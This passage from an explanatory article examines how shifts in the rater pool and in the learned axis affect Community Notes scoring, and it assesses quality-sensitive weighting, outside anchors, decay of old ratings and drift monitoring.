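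The one-axis model's typical error for a single unseen rating is about 0.31, so the typical error for an average of eight is about 0.11. A gap of 0.15 could arise by chance fairly often. Sampling more ratings would make the check more reliable, but they take time to collect, and notes are most useful while a post is still spreading.

The check also depends on the learned axis, because "each side" can only mean raters with positive factors and raters with negative ones. Four Democrats and four Republicans would count as a balanced sample even if all eight trusted official bodies. If 85% of the pool trusts those bodies, a random sample of eight has a 27% chance of containing no sceptics.

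A random sample of raters represents only the pool it is drawn from, so it corrects for who rates a particular note but not for who joined the programme. Opening the programme to more people could make the pool more representative. Meta began testing this in September 2025, when its programme had more than 70,000 contributors, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* (2025). But the new raters still choose whether to take part, and the model has almost no information about someone who has rated only two notes.

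This lack of information can distort scores. The penalties keep new raters near zero on the axis, so the model treats them as neutral. In the earlier example, Ann and Ben's support gave a note an intercept of only 0.12. Two new supporters at zero would give it 0.47, even if they were as partisan as Ann and Ben. X's minimum of ten ratings reduces this problem, but an influx of raters from one camp could still be counted as neutral for a while.

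### Weighting raters by how well they track quality

Goyal and colleagues take the pool as it is and try to learn whose ratings are most informative. Their method, Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization, adds one number for each rater:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + (quality sensitivity × note quality) + (rater factor × note factor)

Note quality has the same role as the note intercept in X's model, where everybody has a quality sensitivity of 1. This model instead estimates each person's sensitivity from how well note quality explains their ratings after allowing for leniency and viewpoint. Someone who rates at random gets a sensitivity near zero and hardly affects the scores, while a strong partisan who also notices bad sources keeps some influence.

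This differs from weighting people by their consistency, which would give a high weight to a partisan who approves everything from one side, even though that person's ratings contribute nothing to the estimate of quality.

The team tested the method on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. For notes with many ratings, the method matched the accuracy of X's model with 26–40% fewer ratings. That could offset much of the 35% fall in ratings per note in the first half of 2026, though only for notes with a similar number of ratings. When the team added simulated coordinated attacks to the real data, the targeted notes' scores moved substantially less than under X's model. In fully simulated data, where the good raters are known, quality sensitivity separated good raters from bad ones with an AUC above 0.94.

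"Accuracy" here means how closely early estimates matched those the model produced once it had many ratings, not whether the notes were true. The team used this comparison because there is no agreed measure of note quality. A method can do well on this test by reaching the pool's eventual verdict sooner, even if that verdict is wrong because the pool is one-sided.

The danger appears in the toy pool with 85% trusting raters if the model has only a party axis. The sceptics' ratings then go in the opposite direction to the estimated quality of all 20 trust notes. The method doesn't allow a sensitivity below zero, so the sceptics would get a sensitivity of zero and their ratings wouldn't count. The popular trust notes would rise from 0.28 to about 0.40, as if all 80 raters had given them 0.9. The sceptics would keep some influence only if they also rated enough notes on which everybody agreed.

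Goyal and colleagues use one ideology axis, but their method can use more. When they tested it with two axes, it still improved prediction and reduced the number of ratings needed. If the model included a trust axis, it would treat the sceptics' ratings as a viewpoint instead of a failure to recognise quality. The method is therefore a useful addition to a model that has the right axes, but it is risky if an important axis is missing.

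### Anchors from outside the ratings

All the methods so far depend on the ratings themselves. A platform could also add outside information, for example by recruiting a panel that resembles the population, weighting raters by age or party, or asking everyone to rate the same set of items.

Weighting the ratings is the easiest option. In the toy pool with 85% trusting raters, each sceptic's rating could count 5.7 times as much as a trusting rater's, to give both camps equal influence. The average for the popular trust notes would return from 0.78 to 0.50. It would also be less precise, since 100 ratings with these weights are only as informative as about 51 unweighted ones. Weights also can't represent people who are absent from the pool, such as non-users when a chatbot company collects ratings only from its own users.

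When weighting raters, the choice of characteristics matters more than the arithmetic. In the companionship example, approval rose from 58% to 69% when AI users made up 85% of the raters. Weighting by party would leave it at 69%, because AI users are overrepresented equally in each party. Only weighting by AI use would bring it back to 58%. A panel that matches the population in age, gender and income could still have too many AI users.

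A fixed set of items also helps analysts compare raters over time. If raters in 2026 and 2030 judge the same 20 notes, analysts can put their positions on one scale, much as they use legislators who serve in several Congresses to compare one Congress with the next. This works only if the items keep their meaning. An analyst who used Pew's yearly question about concern over AI as an anchor for party would have wrongly concluded that the parties swapped places between 2021 and 2026. Replacing a few items at a time would limit such errors, because most of the old items would remain available for comparison.

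X already uses a weak kind of anchor. It first fits the model to the ratings of one large group, using only notes that received at least 75% of their ratings from that group. It then starts the full fit from the result. X's engineers found that without this step, groups with few raters in common could flip to opposite sides of the axis from one run to the next. This keeps the groups aligned but doesn't stop the meaning of the axis from changing, and it makes one group's disagreements the starting point for everyone else.

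Critics of outside anchors can object that somebody must decide which divisions count. A company that balances its panel by party and religion but not by use of AI is making a political choice in which it may have a stake. Learned axes also depend on choices, even if they seem more neutral because nobody selects them. X set the number of axes, the penalties and the conditions for joining, and few users know about these choices. People can at least argue about a published list of characteristics. The ratings can also help check the list, since a strong learned axis that none of the characteristics explains would suggest that one is missing.

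### Letting old ratings fade

A platform can make the axis respond faster by fitting the model only to recent ratings (a time window) or by gradually reducing the weight of older ones (decay). With a half-life of three months, a rating counts half as much after three months and a quarter as much after six.

In the earlier example of slow adjustment, trust took six months to become the axis because the record already held ten months' worth of notes. With five years' worth, it would take three years. With a half-life of three months, it would take about two months, or two-thirds of the half-life, however long the record was.

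Decay would also help with people who change their minds. Suppose the woman who changed sides after 300 of her 400 ratings gave 20 ratings a month. The unweighted fit still places her on her old party's side, but a fit with a half-life of three months would place her 38% of the way from the centre to her new party.

Giving older ratings less weight makes the axis less stable. With a half-life of one month, about three weeks of nothing but trust notes would turn the axis. Occasional raters would also lose their positions. Someone who has rated two notes a month for five years has given 120 ratings, but with a three-month half-life these would count as only about nine. The penalties would then pull this person's position towards zero, and if they are partisan, the model would treat them as neutral.

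Decay can make pool drift worse. If most sceptics have left, a model that discounts their old ratings loses the best remaining evidence that trust divides people. A platform could fit one model to the full record and another to the past few months, and hold back notes on which the two disagree. This would account for both older and newer divisions, but would delay more notes.

X has prioritized stability. In December 2024 it extended its two-week lock, a rule called ScoringDriftGuard, to notes whose status comes from the Expansion model. Before the lock, a visible note loses its helpful status only if it falls at least 0.01 below the threshold, so tiny changes don't repeatedly hide and restore it. These rules stop later drift from changing the status of old notes, but they don't update the axis for new ones. A note published because of ratings from a one-sided pool also keeps its status after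 the pool recovers.

### Watching for drift

X already stops a scoring run automatically if the average error of the first fit is above 0.16. This check catches a failed fit but probably not an axis that misses a division among raters. In the balanced toy pool, the party axis misses the trust division completely, but the average squared error is only about 0.03, because party explains the other 80% of notes.

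A more direct test would be to fit the model separately to two periods and correlate the positions of people who rated in both. Unlike the positions, the correlation doesn't depend on the axis's scale or zero point, and its sign can be ignored. The correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two axes, so it is 1 if the axis hasn't turned and 0 if it has turned by a right angle.

A high correlation between the old and new axes can hide a large change in what the axis measures. In the toy pool where party and trust overlap, going from 20 trust notes to 80 moves the axis from almost pure party to an equal blend of party and trust. The axis turns by only 23 degrees, so the correlation is still 0.92.

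Noise also lowers the correlation, so analysts would need a baseline. They could split each period's ratings at random and fit the halves separately. If halves from the same period correlate at 0.90 and halves from different periods at 0.83, the corrected correlation is 0.83 / 0.90, or 0.92. The test covers only raters who stayed, and a low result could mean either that the axis rotated or that those raters' opinions realigned. Either would be a reason to check which notes had changed position.

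A second test would track how much an extra axis reduces the held-out error. A growing gain suggests that a division outside the main axis is becoming more important. But the gain normally fluctuates a lot. In Andreou and Sirivianos' refits, the gain from a second axis was 0.0152 on the release of 14 June 2026 and 0.0185 on the release of 5 July. Disagreement among raters can hardly have grown by a fifth in three weeks, and the July file had only about a quarter as many usable ratings, so a monitor would have to use comparable samples each time. It should also report the gain separately for each subject, since an intense division over a few notes barely affects the average. A shrinking gain isn't necessarily good news, because the gain also falls when one side of a division leaves.

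Neither test shows whether drift has affected what users see. To find out, a platform could recalculate its verdicts with a fixed pool, such as raters from two years ago who are still active, and compare them with the current pool's verdicts. In the toy example, a fixed pool with equal numbers of trusting raters and sceptics would give the popular trust notes 0.50, while the current pool gives them 0.78. Nudo and colleagues have shown that outsiders can rerun X's production code with a different set of raters, although they removed the busiest raters instead of holding the pool constant. A fixed pool shrinks as people leave, so the platform would have to replace some members regularly. The replacements should overlap with the old members long enough for the platform to check whether the two groups rate alike.

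The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, has recommended continuous data gathering, assessment and reporting on how the company's community notes work. Meta had asked the Board what factors to consider when deciding whether to leave any country out of the feature's planned expansion. The Board said it couldn't answer conclusively without sufficient testing and detailed data on how the algorithm performs in practice.
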